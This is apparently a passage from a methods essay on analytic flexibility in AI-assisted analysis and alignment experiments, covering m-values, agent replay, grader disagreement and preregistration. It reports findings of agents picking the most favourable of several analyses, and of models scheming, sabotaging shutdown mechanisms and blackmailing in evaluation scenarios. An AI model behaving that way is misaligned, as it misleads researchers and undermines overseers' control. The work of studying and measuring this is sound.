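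### Agents' own corrections

The agents often corrected for multiple testing without being told to. In the simulated trials, GPT-6.1-Sol and both Claude models did so for nearly all their significant findings, and they reported a median of 312 to 378 tests. GPT-6-Luna did so for 58%. But none of them returned the corrected p-value as its headline result, and they gave it in the opening of the report for only 7% to 25% of significant findings, depending on the model.

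Putting the corrected value first would make the reports more honest, but it would not make the correction valid. On the full restaurant dataset, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and applied the Holm method, a refinement of Bonferroni, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsets of the same data, it counted from 6 to 194 specifications. The number of tests depends on the data the agent sees, so the correction has its own forking-paths problem.

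Gunsilius and colleagues found that the agent chose 129 distinct analyses across different subsets of the data. A valid Bonferroni correction would have to cover all of them. Correcting for only the 38 that the agent listed would not guarantee validity, but it would still raise a p-value of 0.027 to 1, so the finding would no longer be significant.

### The m-value

The m-value is Miao and colleagues' measure of how unusual a reported result is among the results that other plausible analyses of the same data would give. It is calculated in three steps:

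1. Collect many plausible analyses and their results.
2. Find the share with a result at least as high as the reported one, and the share with a result at least as low.
3. Double the smaller share.

Suppose the school district reports that tutoring adds 3 marks, and AI analysts produce 200 other plausible analyses of the exam data. Four give 3 marks or more, and 196 give less. Doubling the smaller share, 2%, gives an m-value of 0.04. If the district had picked its analysis at random from the same collection, its m-value would be below 0.05 only about 5% of the time. A low value therefore suggests that the reported analysis was not a typical choice.

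The p-value reflects sampling error, while the m-value reflects how much results vary between analyses of the same data. A finding with p = 0.03 and m = 0.04 is significant but fragile, because few other analyses give an estimate as large. If m were 0.60 instead, the finding would be significant and typical of those analyses.

The Agentic Bootstrap collects the analyses. A language model writes the agents' instructions, giving some agents opposing beliefs and others none. A reviewing agent then removes specifications with major errors from the pooled logs. For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed review. This cost about $100, and researchers can reuse the collection for any number of claims about the same data.

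Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams with a declared view on immigration. If the teams had chosen at random from the collection, 5% of these analyses would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among the statistically significant human analyses, 40% did. Significant results tend to be extreme anyway, so it is fairer to compare that 40% with the 16.7% among the agents' own significant analyses.

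They consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. It could also mean that people use methods the agents neglect, as the human finance teams did. About 20% of their analyses used a type of statistical model that never appeared in the collection. An analysis can differ greatly from what agents typically do and still be reasonable.

### What counts as a typical analysis

The m-value depends on which analyses are in the collection, and Gunsilius and colleagues consider this its main weakness. Suppose someone adds 50 analyses by agents with a strong belief in tutoring, and 20 of them give 3 marks or more. The smaller share becomes 24/250, and the m-value rises from 0.04 to 0.19, although the data and the district's analysis haven't changed. Anyone who builds the collection can therefore make a result look more or less typical, much as a researcher can by adding or removing options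 in a grid.

Miao and colleagues accept that the m-value is meaningful only for a stated collection of analyses, and they recommend publishing the procedure that produced the collection. When they rebuilt theirs with Codex and GPT-5.4, 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. However, both collections used the same opposing beliefs. If newer models ignore those beliefs, the agents may explore a narrower range of analyses, which would make more human analyses look extreme.

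Even with a good collection of analyses, the m-value does not show whether a result is right. A result with a low m-value can be correct because the best analyses may be a small minority, as in Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulation, and a result with a high m-value can be wrong because all the analyses share one sample.

### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues correct the p-value itself, and they do not need a collection of alternative analyses. Their method works because the agent leaves behind code that can run on any similar dataset, and because researchers can start the agent again with the same instructions:

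1. Run the agent on the full dataset, and keep its chosen analysis, its code and its p-value.
2. Draw many random subsets of the data and run the saved code on each. Sort them into favourable subsets, where the p-value is at least as small as the original, and unfavourable ones.
3. Start a fresh copy of the agent on some subsets of each kind, and record how often it chooses the original analysis again.
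4. Use the two rates to adjust the original p-value.

If there is no effect, an analysis fixed in advance gives a p-value of p or less in a fraction p of datasets. Let a be the probability that the agent chooses this analysis when the data are favourable, and b the probability when they are not. Then in a fraction p × a of all datasets the data are favourable and the agent chooses the analysis. In a fraction (1 − p) × b they are unfavourable and it chooses the analysis anyway. The corrected p-value is the favourable share of the datasets in which it chooses the analysis:

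corrected p = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If a and b are equal, the agent's choice does not depend on the result, and the p-value stays the same. If a is larger than b, the p-value goes up.

The formula gives the right answer in the simplified forking-paths example, where the analyst tests either men or women, whichever shows the larger difference. Suppose the analyst reports the men, with p = 0.05. When the men's p-value is 0.05 or less, the women's is even smaller only 2.5% of the time on average, so a is 0.975. The analyst chooses the men half the time overall, so b is 0.475. The corrected p-value is (0.05 × 0.975)/0.5 = 0.0975, which matches the true false-positive rate of 9.75%.

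### One result under both methods

Gunsilius and colleagues applied their method to a request written as if by a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, who wanted the most compelling finding about immigration and support for welfare. GPT-6-Luna fitted the same regression to six welfare outcomes. All six estimates were negative, and it chose support for the unemployed because that estimate was the clearest (p = 0.0123). The agent went against the requester's apparent preference, but it still picked the strongest of six results. In its log, it described the other five regressions as a check of breadth.

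The researchers replayed the agent on 500 favourable and 500 unfavourable subsets, each containing 16 of the 46 countries. It chose the original analysis on 79 of the favourable subsets (15.8%) and 32 of the unfavourable ones (6.4%). The corrected p-value is 0.0123 × 0.158 / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064), or about 0.03. The finding remained significant, but the evidence was weaker than the agent had reported.

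The m-value was 0.23, which did not indicate a problem. Among 811 analyses by agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral instructions, about 12% had a z-score at least as negative. The result was ordinary for this dataset, even though the agent was about two and a half times as likely to choose that analysis when the data were favourable. A researcher can use the m-value or a multiverse analysis to check whether other analyses agree, but needs the replay to check whether the agent's p-value can be trusted.

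### How well replay works

The researchers tested the correction on data with no real effect, where 5% of results should be significant. In one simulation, they replaced the agent with a simple program that tested six independent outcomes and reported the one with the smallest p-value 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. Its false-positive rate is therefore 0.8 × (1 − 0.95^6) + 0.2 × 0.05 = 22%. The other two rows of the table use GPT-6-Luna.

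| Data with no effect | Significant before correction | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Six outcomes, known selection rule | 22% | 4.2% |
| Simulated employment programme | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Three published experiments, fake treatment | 97.1% | 5.9% |

The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. When the employment programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the replay test detected an effect in 49.5% of datasets, while a test of employment chosen in advance detected it in 78.8%. For an effect of 9.6 points, the rates were 87.9% and 99.0%. A researcher therefore does better to name the outcome in advance, provided they name the right one.

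Replay is also expensive. The simulated trials needed up to 640 reruns of the agent for each finding, which would cost about $1,075 at the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, though the models and tasks differ. The agent also rarely repeated its original choice of analysis, doing so on 10.1% of the favourable subsets and 0.3% of the unfavourable ones. For 19 of 99 findings it never did, so there was no corrected estimate and the researchers treated the result as non-significant.

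### What replay assumes

The guarantee holds for large samples, and only under several conditions:

- **The agent behaves similarly on smaller data.** Each subset in the simulated trials had 200 participants instead of 2,000. If a pattern attracts the agent in the full dataset but is too weak to notice in a subset, the correction can be too small, and more reruns won't fix it.
- **The agent has a reasonable chance of repeating its choice.** Vague instructions make this less likely, because the agent may find something different every time.
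- **The agent describes its analysis accurately.** The researchers ask each copy to state its model and null hypothesis and then judge whether they match the original. For the restaurant data, they had a stronger model check these judgements.
- **The original test is sound and the units are independent.** The method can't repair a wrong standard error. If pupils share a school, the researcher has to draw whole schools.
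- **The instructions do not depend on the data.** Replay measures the agent's selection, not that of a person who reads the result and asks for another analysis.

The last condition will often fail. If a researcher rewrites the request three times before accepting an answer, rerunning the final request can't reproduce the choices made along the way.

The copies' data must also show no sign of being unusual. In early trials, agents noticed that a subset was smaller than its documentation stated and spent time trying to reconcile the two, so Gunsilius and colleagues edited the documentation to match. They also drew subsets without replacement, because the duplicated records in an ordinary bootstrap sample could change an agent's behaviour.

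### Checking an agent on shuffled data

An easier check is to give the agent data with no effect and count how often it reports a significant one. In a randomised experiment, the researcher shuffles the treatment labels, as in a joint test, and gives the agent the shuffled dataset with the instructions intended for the real analysis. If the agent's selection does no harm, it will report a significant effect about 5% of the time. At that rate, three or more significant results in ten shuffled datasets would occur only about 1% of the time. Ten datasets would almost certainly have been enough to detect the problem in GPT-6-Luna, which found effects of fake treatments in 97% of datasets.

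This shows whether an agent tends to select results under a given set of instructions, but it doesn't correct a particular result. With more runs, a researcher could do that too. For example, if the agent analyses 99 shuffled datasets and in 4 of them reports a p-value at least as small as the one for the real data, the adjusted p-value is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.05. This applies the minP idea to the agent's whole search instead of a fixed grid, so nobody has to list the specifications.

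The agent must not be able to tell the real data from the shuffled copies. Claude Sonnet 5.5 often recognised the restaurant study. An agent that knows the published answer may report it for the real data and search freely in the shuffled copies. Using unpublished data avoids most of this risk.

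## What choices does an alignment experiment contain, and which are cheap to exhaust?

Simonsohn and colleagues could vary only their analysis of the hurricanes, because the hurricanes themselves could not be repeated. Researchers studying an AI model's behaviour can also run the model again with a different prompt, scenario or version, though some of these changes take far more resources than others.

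### From scenario to percentage

Suppose researchers want to measure how often a model sabotages the work its users give it. They write a system prompt, the standing instructions that describe the model's role, and a set of scenarios that each contain a task, some tools and an opportunity for sabotage. They run the model several times on each scenario, because its behaviour varies between runs, and store the transcripts. A grader model scores each transcript from 0 to 100, and the researchers count scores above a cutoff as sabotage. They then decide how to treat refusals and combine the results into one rate.

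Most of these steps have several defensible options. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists 31 choices, in seven groups, that researchers can adjust until they get the result they want. The last column below adds what trying another option requires.

| Group | Choices | Cost of another option |
|---|---|---|
| Agent selection | model family and version, sampling settings, token budget, fine-tuned or base model | new answers, or new training |
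| Scaffolding and environment | memory, tools, placement of instructions, number of agents, timing of requests | new answers |
| Prompts | wording, worked examples, length, retrieved documents, order of instructions | new answers |
| Experimental design | tasks, scenarios, number of runs | new answers |
| Response processing | parsing, refusals, validity checks, retries | rescoring, except for retries |
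| Analysis | outcome measure, aggregation, test, adjustment, number of metrics, exclusions | rescoring |
| Reporting | which results to publish, whether to present exploration as planned, whether to disclose pilots | none |

The list has no separate entry for the grader model, although researchers are supposed to name its version and prompt in Vaccaro's preregistration template. In alignment experiments, the grader can matter as much as anything on the list.

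Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI agents are unusually open to selective reporting because they are both flexible and cheap. Studies of people are flexible, but recruiting and paying participants limits how many versions researchers can try. Traditional machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed test sets and metrics leave researchers fewer choices. With an AI agent, researchers can write the prompt however they like, and trying another one may take seconds and cost pennies.

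### 2,430 tests for anchoring

To show how far results can vary, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, a human bias in which a number people have just seen pulls their estimates towards it. She combined these options:

- 9 models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families
- 3 system prompts (a human-like persona, an incentive, or none)
- 3 anchor distances (high, medium and low)
- 3 ways of presenting the anchor
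- 5 estimation questions
- 2 rules for outliers (keep or exclude)

This gives 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications. For each, she calculated an anchoring index, which is near 0 if the anchor has no effect and positive if estimates move towards the anchor. In studies of people, the index is typically between 0.3 and 0.6. Her results ranged from negative values, where the models' estimates moved away from the anchor, to values above 1.

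A researcher could use this grid to report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reversed anchoring. The researcher could also present the finding as robust because it held across three models, even though there are 84 ways to choose three models out of nine.

Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative and does not claim to show whether language models anchor. The curve also mixes different kinds of variation. The nine models may really differ, and if so, a wide curve correctly answers a question about language models in general. Del Giudice and Gangestad would probably not call the models equivalent options. A careful study would average over several estimation questions instead of reporting one, so two such studies of the same model should disagree less than the extremes of the curve suggest.

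### Three levels of cost

A researcher can vary only one of Vaccaro's six choices, the rule for outliers, after the models have answered. The other five give 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 1,215 combinations, and each needs its own data. As in the honesty example, rescoring stored answers takes little work, but a new prompt means running the model again and grading the results. Changing the training data, the learning rate or the random seed (the number that sets the random elements of training) takes the most work, because the researcher has to repeat the training, then collect and grade new answers.

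The difference is easiest to see in an invented grid for a lab that trains a model and measures its rate of sabotage.

| Choice | Options | Cost of another option |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rule | 2 | arithmetic |
| Cutoff | 5 | arithmetic |
| Way of averaging over scenarios | 2 | arithmetic |
| Grader model | 3 | one call per stored answer |
| System prompt | 3 | new answers |
| Scenario set | 4 | new answers |
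| Temperature | 2 | new answers |
| Training seed | 3 | new training |

The grid has 4,320 specifications. The first four choices give 2 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 60 ways to score a set of answers, and the last four give 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 72 sets of answers. With 200 answers in each set, the lab needs 3 trained models, 14,400 answers and 43,200 grader calls. A sixth cutoff would add 864 specifications without requiring new models, answers or grader calls. A fourth training seed would add 1,440, but the lab would have to train another model, collect 4,800 more answers and make 14,400 more grader calls.

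### Rescoring the same answers

Researchers have begun to measure how much scoring alone can change an alignment result, especially in work on emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and the model began to recommend violence in ordinary conversations.

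Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored identical answers from such models under different grader configurations. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the grader and on whether a score exactly at the cutoff counted as misaligned. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless data about unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. That rate is smaller than the 9.2-point spread from scoring.

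Changing only the cutoff usually affects a comparison less. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reclassified 509,453 stored answers from 95 evaluations at five cutoffs between 20 and 40. At every cutoff, nearly all the models had a lower rate of misalignment after consistency training than before. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), cutoffs from 50 to 90 changed the absolute rates, but the difference between before and after fine-tuning kept the same pattern across four models and three tasks. These checks are useful and take almost no extra compute, but they use the same grader, so its mistakes remain.

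Using a different grader can reverse a comparison. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 stored answers from two Llama models, which had received harmful requests along with text designed to make them comply. The evaluators included a list of refusal phrases, safety classifiers and prompts for a grader model. One of the researchers also labelled all the answers by hand. Two of the evaluators disagreed about which model was more vulnerable:

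| Evaluator | Llama 2, harmful answers | Llama 3, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers (89%), but they disagreed on 39 of the 48 answers that the human annotator counted as harmful. When a behaviour is rare, graders can agree on almost all answers and still disagree on most of the ones that determine its rate.

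Some of the disagreement came from classifier mistakes rather than defensible differences. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the human annotator did not count as harmful, and 32 of them were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 answers that the annotator did count as harmful, mostly fake news and fake reviews. If a lab added both classifiers to its grid as equally good options, the spread in its results would include their errors as well as the uncertainty it meant to measure. The human labels are also imperfect, since they come from one person.

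The choice of grader mattered much less when the effect was large. All eight graders found that a second attack, which altered the models' internals, worked more often than the first, by 58 to 91 percentage points.

In a similar choice, *MUSE* (2026) compared two possible graders on the same 190 conversation turns. GPT-4o counted 12.1% as compliance with a harmful request, and GPT-5.2 counted 4.7%. The researchers chose GPT-5.2 because it was stricter and because GPT-4o was also the attacker and one of the models under test. The second reason is more convincing because they could have given it before seeing either rate.

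There can also be a principled rule for counting refusals, but it depends on the behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for emergent misalignment that covers eight behaviours. It keeps refusals in the denominator for dangerous content, because refusing is the desired answer, and excludes them for deception, because a refusal contains no statement to compare with the truth. By that standard, the lab with the honesty training should have excluded refusals.

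They also found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could misbehave in quite different ways, so averaging over behaviours can hide differences between models as well as create them.

With longer transcripts, an analyst also has to choose the unit the grader judges, such as a single tool call or a whole chain of actions. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, point this out in *Transect*, which describes a tool for analysing long agent runs. Other researchers can re-examine the stored labels without calling the graders again, but rerunning the graders may produce different labels.

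### How a grader's mistakes change a conclusion

A grader can be wrong fairly often without reversing a comparison, provided it makes the same mistakes on both sides. Suppose training really reduces deceptive answers from 20% to 12%, and a grader catches 80% of deceptive answers but also flags 10% of honest ones. It will report these rates:

- before training: 0.8 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 24.0%
- after training: 0.8 × 12% + 0.1 × 88% = 18.4%

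The measured fall is 5.6 points instead of 8, so the grader understates the effect but gets the direction right. Suppose training also makes the model more guarded, and the grader mistakes this for evasion and flags 20% of honest answers. The measured rate after training becomes 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 88% = 27.2%. The lab would report a 3.2-point rise in deception even though it fell by 8 points. A new cutoff or a larger sample might not reveal the problem.

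This kind of shift is a known weakness of safety graders. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes how a grader tested on one model's answers can perform worse on another's because the language differs. The study's graders did only slightly better on average than a coin flip on 6,442 human-verified examples. Those examples came from adversarial tests, where attackers try to make models misbehave, so graders may do better on ordinary answers.

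Social scientists face the same problem when they use language models to label texts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies, such as deciding whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. The study used 18 language models with at least five prompts per task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. For each hypothesis, it compared the conclusion from the model's labels with the one from human labels.

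The conclusions differed for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and about half with the smallest ones. This is the risk for a researcher who picks a reasonable model and prompt at random. A researcher who searched through all of them could do much worse:

- Where the human labels showed no significant effect, at least one configuration produced one for 94.4% of hypotheses.
- Where the human labels showed a significant effect, at least one configuration hid it in 98.1% of cases.
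- At least one configuration gave a significant effect in the opposite direction in 68.3% of cases.

These are disagreements with human labels, which also come from a limited sample of texts. The models were from GPT-4o's generation or earlier, so current models may make fewer mistakes.

Prompt choice accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors, compared with 21% for task characteristics. The strongest predictor of error was how close the p-value was to 0.05, and error rates approached 70% near that threshold. A small change in the labels is enough to move a result that close to 0.05 across the threshold, so searching through prompts can still produce the result a researcher wants.

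Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels alone gave a false-positive rate of around 10%, compared with 30–40% for methods that mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. However, a sample that small will miss many real effects. An alignment lab can also use human labels to check its grader. The labeled outputs should come from both the trained and the untrained model, because checking only one can't detect the shift in the example above.

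### New prompts and new scenarios

Rescoring cannot show what the model would have done under different instructions. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) systematically varied the instructions in 400 scenarios where an agent has a harmless task and an opportunity to scheme, meaning to pursue a misaligned goal covertly. With no added goal or pressure, the models schemed in 22–32% of scenarios. Adding a long-term goal, such as self-preservation, raised the rates for four of the models to 74–81%. Pressure alone, such as a threat to replace the agent if it failed, added only 2 to 8.5 percentage points.

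Rates with and without a competing goal have different estimands, so they belong in separate grids.

Scenario selection also affects the rates. Ruan and colleagues first ran four models on each candidate scenario, with a long-term goal and a hint, and kept the scenario only if a grader model judged that at least one of the four had schemed. This is a sensible way to build a stress test, but the resulting rates shouldn't be used as estimates of how often models scheme in general.

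They checked the grader against human labels and reported 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision (the share of its positive verdicts that were right) and 100% recall (the share of real cases it caught). These figures are consistent only if the grader flagged every transcript in the sample. The check therefore shows that about one in six positive verdicts was wrong, but not whether the grader can correctly identify negative cases.

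Instructions to other models in the experiment matter as well. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a model acting as auditor designed the interaction with the model under test. In one setting, the auditor was told that its ultimate goal was to get the other model to secretly sabotage its task, and in another that sentence was left out. Whether an auditor can provoke sabotage is again a different estimand from whether sabotage happens unprovoked.

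Sometimes a rewording suggests a different explanation for the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues describe experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite an instruction to allow shutdown. Later researchers traced much of this behaviour, which had looked like self-preservation, to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

A published scenario can also stop eliciting the behavior it was designed to test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran two scenarios, one involving blackmail and the other corporate espionage, from a well-known 2025 study of agents under pressure. None of the 48 runs, across 16 combinations of settings, ended in the harmful action. But with about three runs per combination, a model that misbehaved 60% of the time would still have a 6% chance (0.4³) of producing three clean runs. Some blackmail runs also reached the length limit before the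 model had finished refusing, so the limit was another choice that affected the results. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

Vaccaro's phrase "seconds and pennies" applies to short questions. Pilditch and colleagues analysed a single run in which an agent and its 79 sub-agents generated 13 million tokens while trying to produce a machine-learning paper. At that length, running each of the 1,215 combinations in Vaccaro's anchoring grid once would take nearly 16 billion tokens. The UK researchers note that evaluators can run relatively few repetitions of such tasks, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a prompt from chance.

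### New training runs

Training choices are the hardest to exhaust. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned 8 models on 13 datasets (104 runs), and for 12 of the datasets they also trained matched controls on harmless answers to the same prompts. They used one seed and one training configuration, so the results don't show how much a rate would vary if they repeated the same training. A second seed would double the number of training runs. But they could compare the ordering of models under 3 × 5 = 15 combinations of cutoffs without collecting any new answers.

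Machine-learning researchers met this problem before the current wave of alignment experiments. Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, brought multiverse analysis to the field, but they judged an exhaustive search intractable because settings such as the learning rate can take any value in a range. They replaced it with a cheaper procedure:

1. Train models at an initial spread of settings and record the results.
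2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the result at every untried setting, along with the uncertainty of each prediction.
3. Choose the next settings to reduce the total uncertainty as much as possible, train there and update the predictions.

The aim is to map the whole space of settings. Ordinary tuning does this poorly because it searches for the best result and so concentrates on settings that look promising.

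Bell and colleagues applied the procedure to a dispute about Adam and stochastic gradient descent, two standard methods for adjusting a network's weights during training. An earlier paper had reported that gradient descent with an addition called momentum performed better, but later replications had found settings where it did not. The new analysis found that gradient descent performed better over a wide range of learning rates and Adam performed better below about 0.001, so each side had real results to support it. The learning rate accounted for almost all the variation.

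Even this procedure used many training runs. A second study, on the number of examples a network processes at once, took 224 runs. Nine failed to converge and another 115 fitted the training data too poorly to include, leaving 100.

### Partial multiverses

Nobody appears to have published a full multiverse of an alignment experiment, one that varies the model, prompts, scenarios, grader and scoring rules together and reports every result. Gupta and colleagues came closest for scoring, but they started from stored answers. Ruan and colleagues varied the agents' instructions over hundreds of scenarios, but used one grader for the main results. Vaccaro combined several kinds of choice, but studied anchoring, which is a bias in judgement and not a form of misalignment.

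In the invented sabotage grid, each trained model has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations of system prompt, scenario set and temperature. A lab that can run only 8 of them can choose them so that every option appears at least twice, then apply all 60 scoring methods to each. This would give 480 specifications per trained model from 1,600 answers, but it could miss effects that depend on a particular combination of prompt and scenario.

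Putting the same effort into scoring choices alone would produce a less informative specification curve. A lab with one prompt, one scenario set and one trained model can still run 60 specifications by varying the scoring, and all 60 may agree even if the result depends on the prompt.

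## Does running every specification protect alignment experiments better than preregistration?

A preregistered plan usually commits the lab to one prompt, one grader and one scoring rule, so the lab can miss that a result depends on the prompt. The same can happen with a grid of analyses that varies only the scoring. Researchers disagree about whether preregistration or running every specification matters more now that many experiments on AI models cost very little.

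### Do cheap experiments need a plan?

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) proposed using language models in place of people in economic experiments. In a passage that Vaccaro quotes, they argued that preregistration works for ordinary experiments because high fixed costs already discourage researchers from trying many versions, but that its benefit is hard to see when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds.

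They rely instead on repeating an experiment in many forms and publishing the code. In one experiment, they asked GPT-4 whether a shop that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm is acting fairly. They varied the price and the political views they assigned to the model, then repeated the experiment in 10 languages, with 10 rewordings, and with 10 versions that GPT-4 had written to produce different answers.

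Vaccaro replies that preregistration is more necessary when studies are easy to run, because researchers can search until a version works and readers will see only that version. Meta-analyses are a precedent, since registries for them have wide support because researchers have so much freedom over what to include, even though anyone can reanalyse the existing literature with little effort. She answers the objection that any single registered specification is arbitrary by saying that researchers can register the whole grid of specifications with an aggregation rule, such as a specification curve, a pooled estimate or a worst-case summary.

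The two sides have different uses in mind. Horton and colleagues want simulations to suggest ideas that researchers then test on people, so a later experiment can expose a false lead. An alignment experiment may be the last check before a company releases a model, so a false result there does more damage. This favours Vaccaro's side.

Bell and colleagues call the two safeguards complementary, because registering a multiverse keeps the commitment of a plan and still leaves room for exploration.

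There is little direct evidence on how much preregistration changes published results. Vaccaro writes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, citing three comparisons, all from psychology and none involving experiments on AI models. Researchers choose whether to preregister, so the two groups may differ in other ways. One of the comparisons used registered reports, so part of the difference it found may come from the journals' promise to publish any result.

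### One experiment under four regimes

The lab with the honesty training has 12 specifications, with results ranging from an 8.0-point fall in the deceptive rate to a 2.3-point rise. What readers learn depends on which safeguard the lab uses.

| What the lab does | What it publishes | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Registers one path (grader A, sales prompts, refusals count as not deceptive) | a fall of 8.0 points, p = 0.03 | training reduced deception |
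| Runs and publishes all 12 | results from −2.3 to 8.0 points | the answer depends on the refusal rule |
| Publishes a grid without the rule that excludes refusals | six falls of 4.0 to 8.0 points | training reduced deception, and the finding is robust |
| Registers all 12 and a decision rule | medians of 6.5 and 1.2 points under the two refusal rules | training mainly made the model refuse more |

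In the first regime, the p-value of 0.03 is valid because the lab could not choose its analysis based on the result. But if the lab had registered the other refusal rule, it would just as honestly have published a fall of 0.4 points (p = 0.94). A better plan would combine all 600 prompts. With grader A, the deceptive rate then falls from 19.0% to 13.0% if refusals count as not deceptive (p = 0.005), and from 20.7% to 19.0% if the lab excludes them (p = 0.5). The larger sample reduces the noise, but the result still depends on the refusal rule.

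In the second regime, readers can see the split, but the lab still chooses what goes in the abstract. It could truthfully write that the deceptive rate fell in 11 of 12 specifications, that the median fall was 3.25 points, or that a joint test gave p = 0.03. Another version of that joint test gave 0.12.

The trimmed grid looks the most convincing of the four. It would mislead people if the lab claimed that the model's answers had become more honest, but not if the lab claimed only that its prompts now lead to fewer deceptive answers.

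The outcome under the fourth regime depends on the decision rule. If the registered rule requires a median of at least 3 points across all 12 estimates, the training passes with 3.25. If it requires a median of at least 3 points under each refusal rule separately, the training fails, because one median is 1.2. Registration stops the lab from changing the decision rule later, but it doesn't make the rule a good one. Someone has to notice beforehand that estimates under the two refusal rules measure different things.

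### Six threats

The table compares the safeguards against six threats. It assumes that the lab follows its plan and publishes everything it says it will.

| Threat | One registered plan | Full grid, no plan | Registered grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective reporting | prevents it, if the plan is specific | prevents it for estimates, but not for the summary | prevents it for both |
| Arbitrary single path | no protection | shows the alternatives | shows the alternatives |
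| Biased grid | does not arise | no protection | stops changes after the results, but not a biased first list |
| Secret trials before the plan | little protection | does not arise, but the lab can trim the grid by result | little protection |
| Flaw shared by every specification | no protection | no protection | no protection |
| Checks by outsiders | they can compare the paper with the plan | they can rerun the grid, given the materials | they can do both |

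Some grids are biased by accident. On Gelman's blog, *He fit the same statistical models with three different software and got much different estimates* (2026) describes a test in which Scott Cunningham used Claude Code to estimate the effect of new mental health centres on homicide in Brazilian municipalities. He ran 16 specifications in six software packages, two each for R, Python and Stata. For the same specification, the estimated increase in the homicide rate could be 0.45 with one package and 2.38 with another, apparently because the packages handle a failed step in the calculation differently. Few researchers would think to list the software package as an analytic choice.

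Bell and colleagues accept that the search space is also a choice. They consider choosing a space more principled than choosing single points, because the researcher must state which settings could matter and within what range, and others can then object or add to the list.

Secret trials are harder to deal with. Suppose a lab tries 15 prompts on a model with no real effect, finds one that gives a significant result, and then registers a plan with that prompt. If the 15 tests are independent, there is a 54% chance of finding at least one. The harm depends on what the lab does next:

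- If it reports the answers it already has, the plan is worthless.
- If it collects new answers to new scenarios, the chance of a false positive returns to 5%.
- If it reruns the same scenarios, any quirk of those scenarios will appear again, so the new test is only partly independent.

New data do not help when the selected effect is real but narrow. If the honesty lab found in a pilot study that excluding refusals removes most of the improvement, it could preregister a rule that includes them and collect new answers. The result would probably hold up, because the training does make the model refuse more.

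Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot studies, and to state that data collection has not begun. She concedes that dishonest researchers can lie, but thinks a public record makes lying riskier. She also allows staged plans, in which a lab registers how pilot results will change the design, such as using harder questions if pilot accuracy is above 90%. When AI agents run the pilots, a lab could publish their complete logs.

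### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can rerun most published analyses if they can get the data and code. The political scientist Xu (2026) used an automated workflow to rerun 3,382 statistical models from 384 studies. The share of papers that reproduced in full rose from 29.6% before journals adopted data and code rules to 79.8% afterwards. Among papers with accessible materials, 94.4% (237 of 251) reproduced in full. Missing materials therefore seem to have been a bigger obstacle than wrong numbers.

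A written description is a weaker basis for checking an analysis than code. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 48 papers whose results people had already reproduced. The agents largely recovered the published results, but some attempts failed because the papers did not describe their methods in enough detail. Publishing the grid as code avoids this problem.

Neither kind of check can reveal the trials that researchers ran before the published analysis. Vaccaro uses this point to argue against the view that open code is enough for AI experiments because anyone can rerun them cheaply. The code reproduces only one analysis path, and reviewers with deadlines are unlikely to try others. She would put the burden on the researchers, who know what they tried.

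Another difficulty with alignment experiments is that outsiders often can't get the model. Horton and colleagues ran their first experiments on versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since withdrawn, and they warn that access to proprietary models is uncertain. Vaccaro recommends archiving every input and output, partly because a provider can change a model without changing its name. With only the archive, an outsider can rescore the stored answers but can't try another prompt.

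Passing these checks doesn't make a study good. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, argues against AI review systems that filter out papers that lack features such as preregistration or robustness checks. She considers reproducible results and genuine citations necessary but not sufficient for a valid paper.

### Random audits

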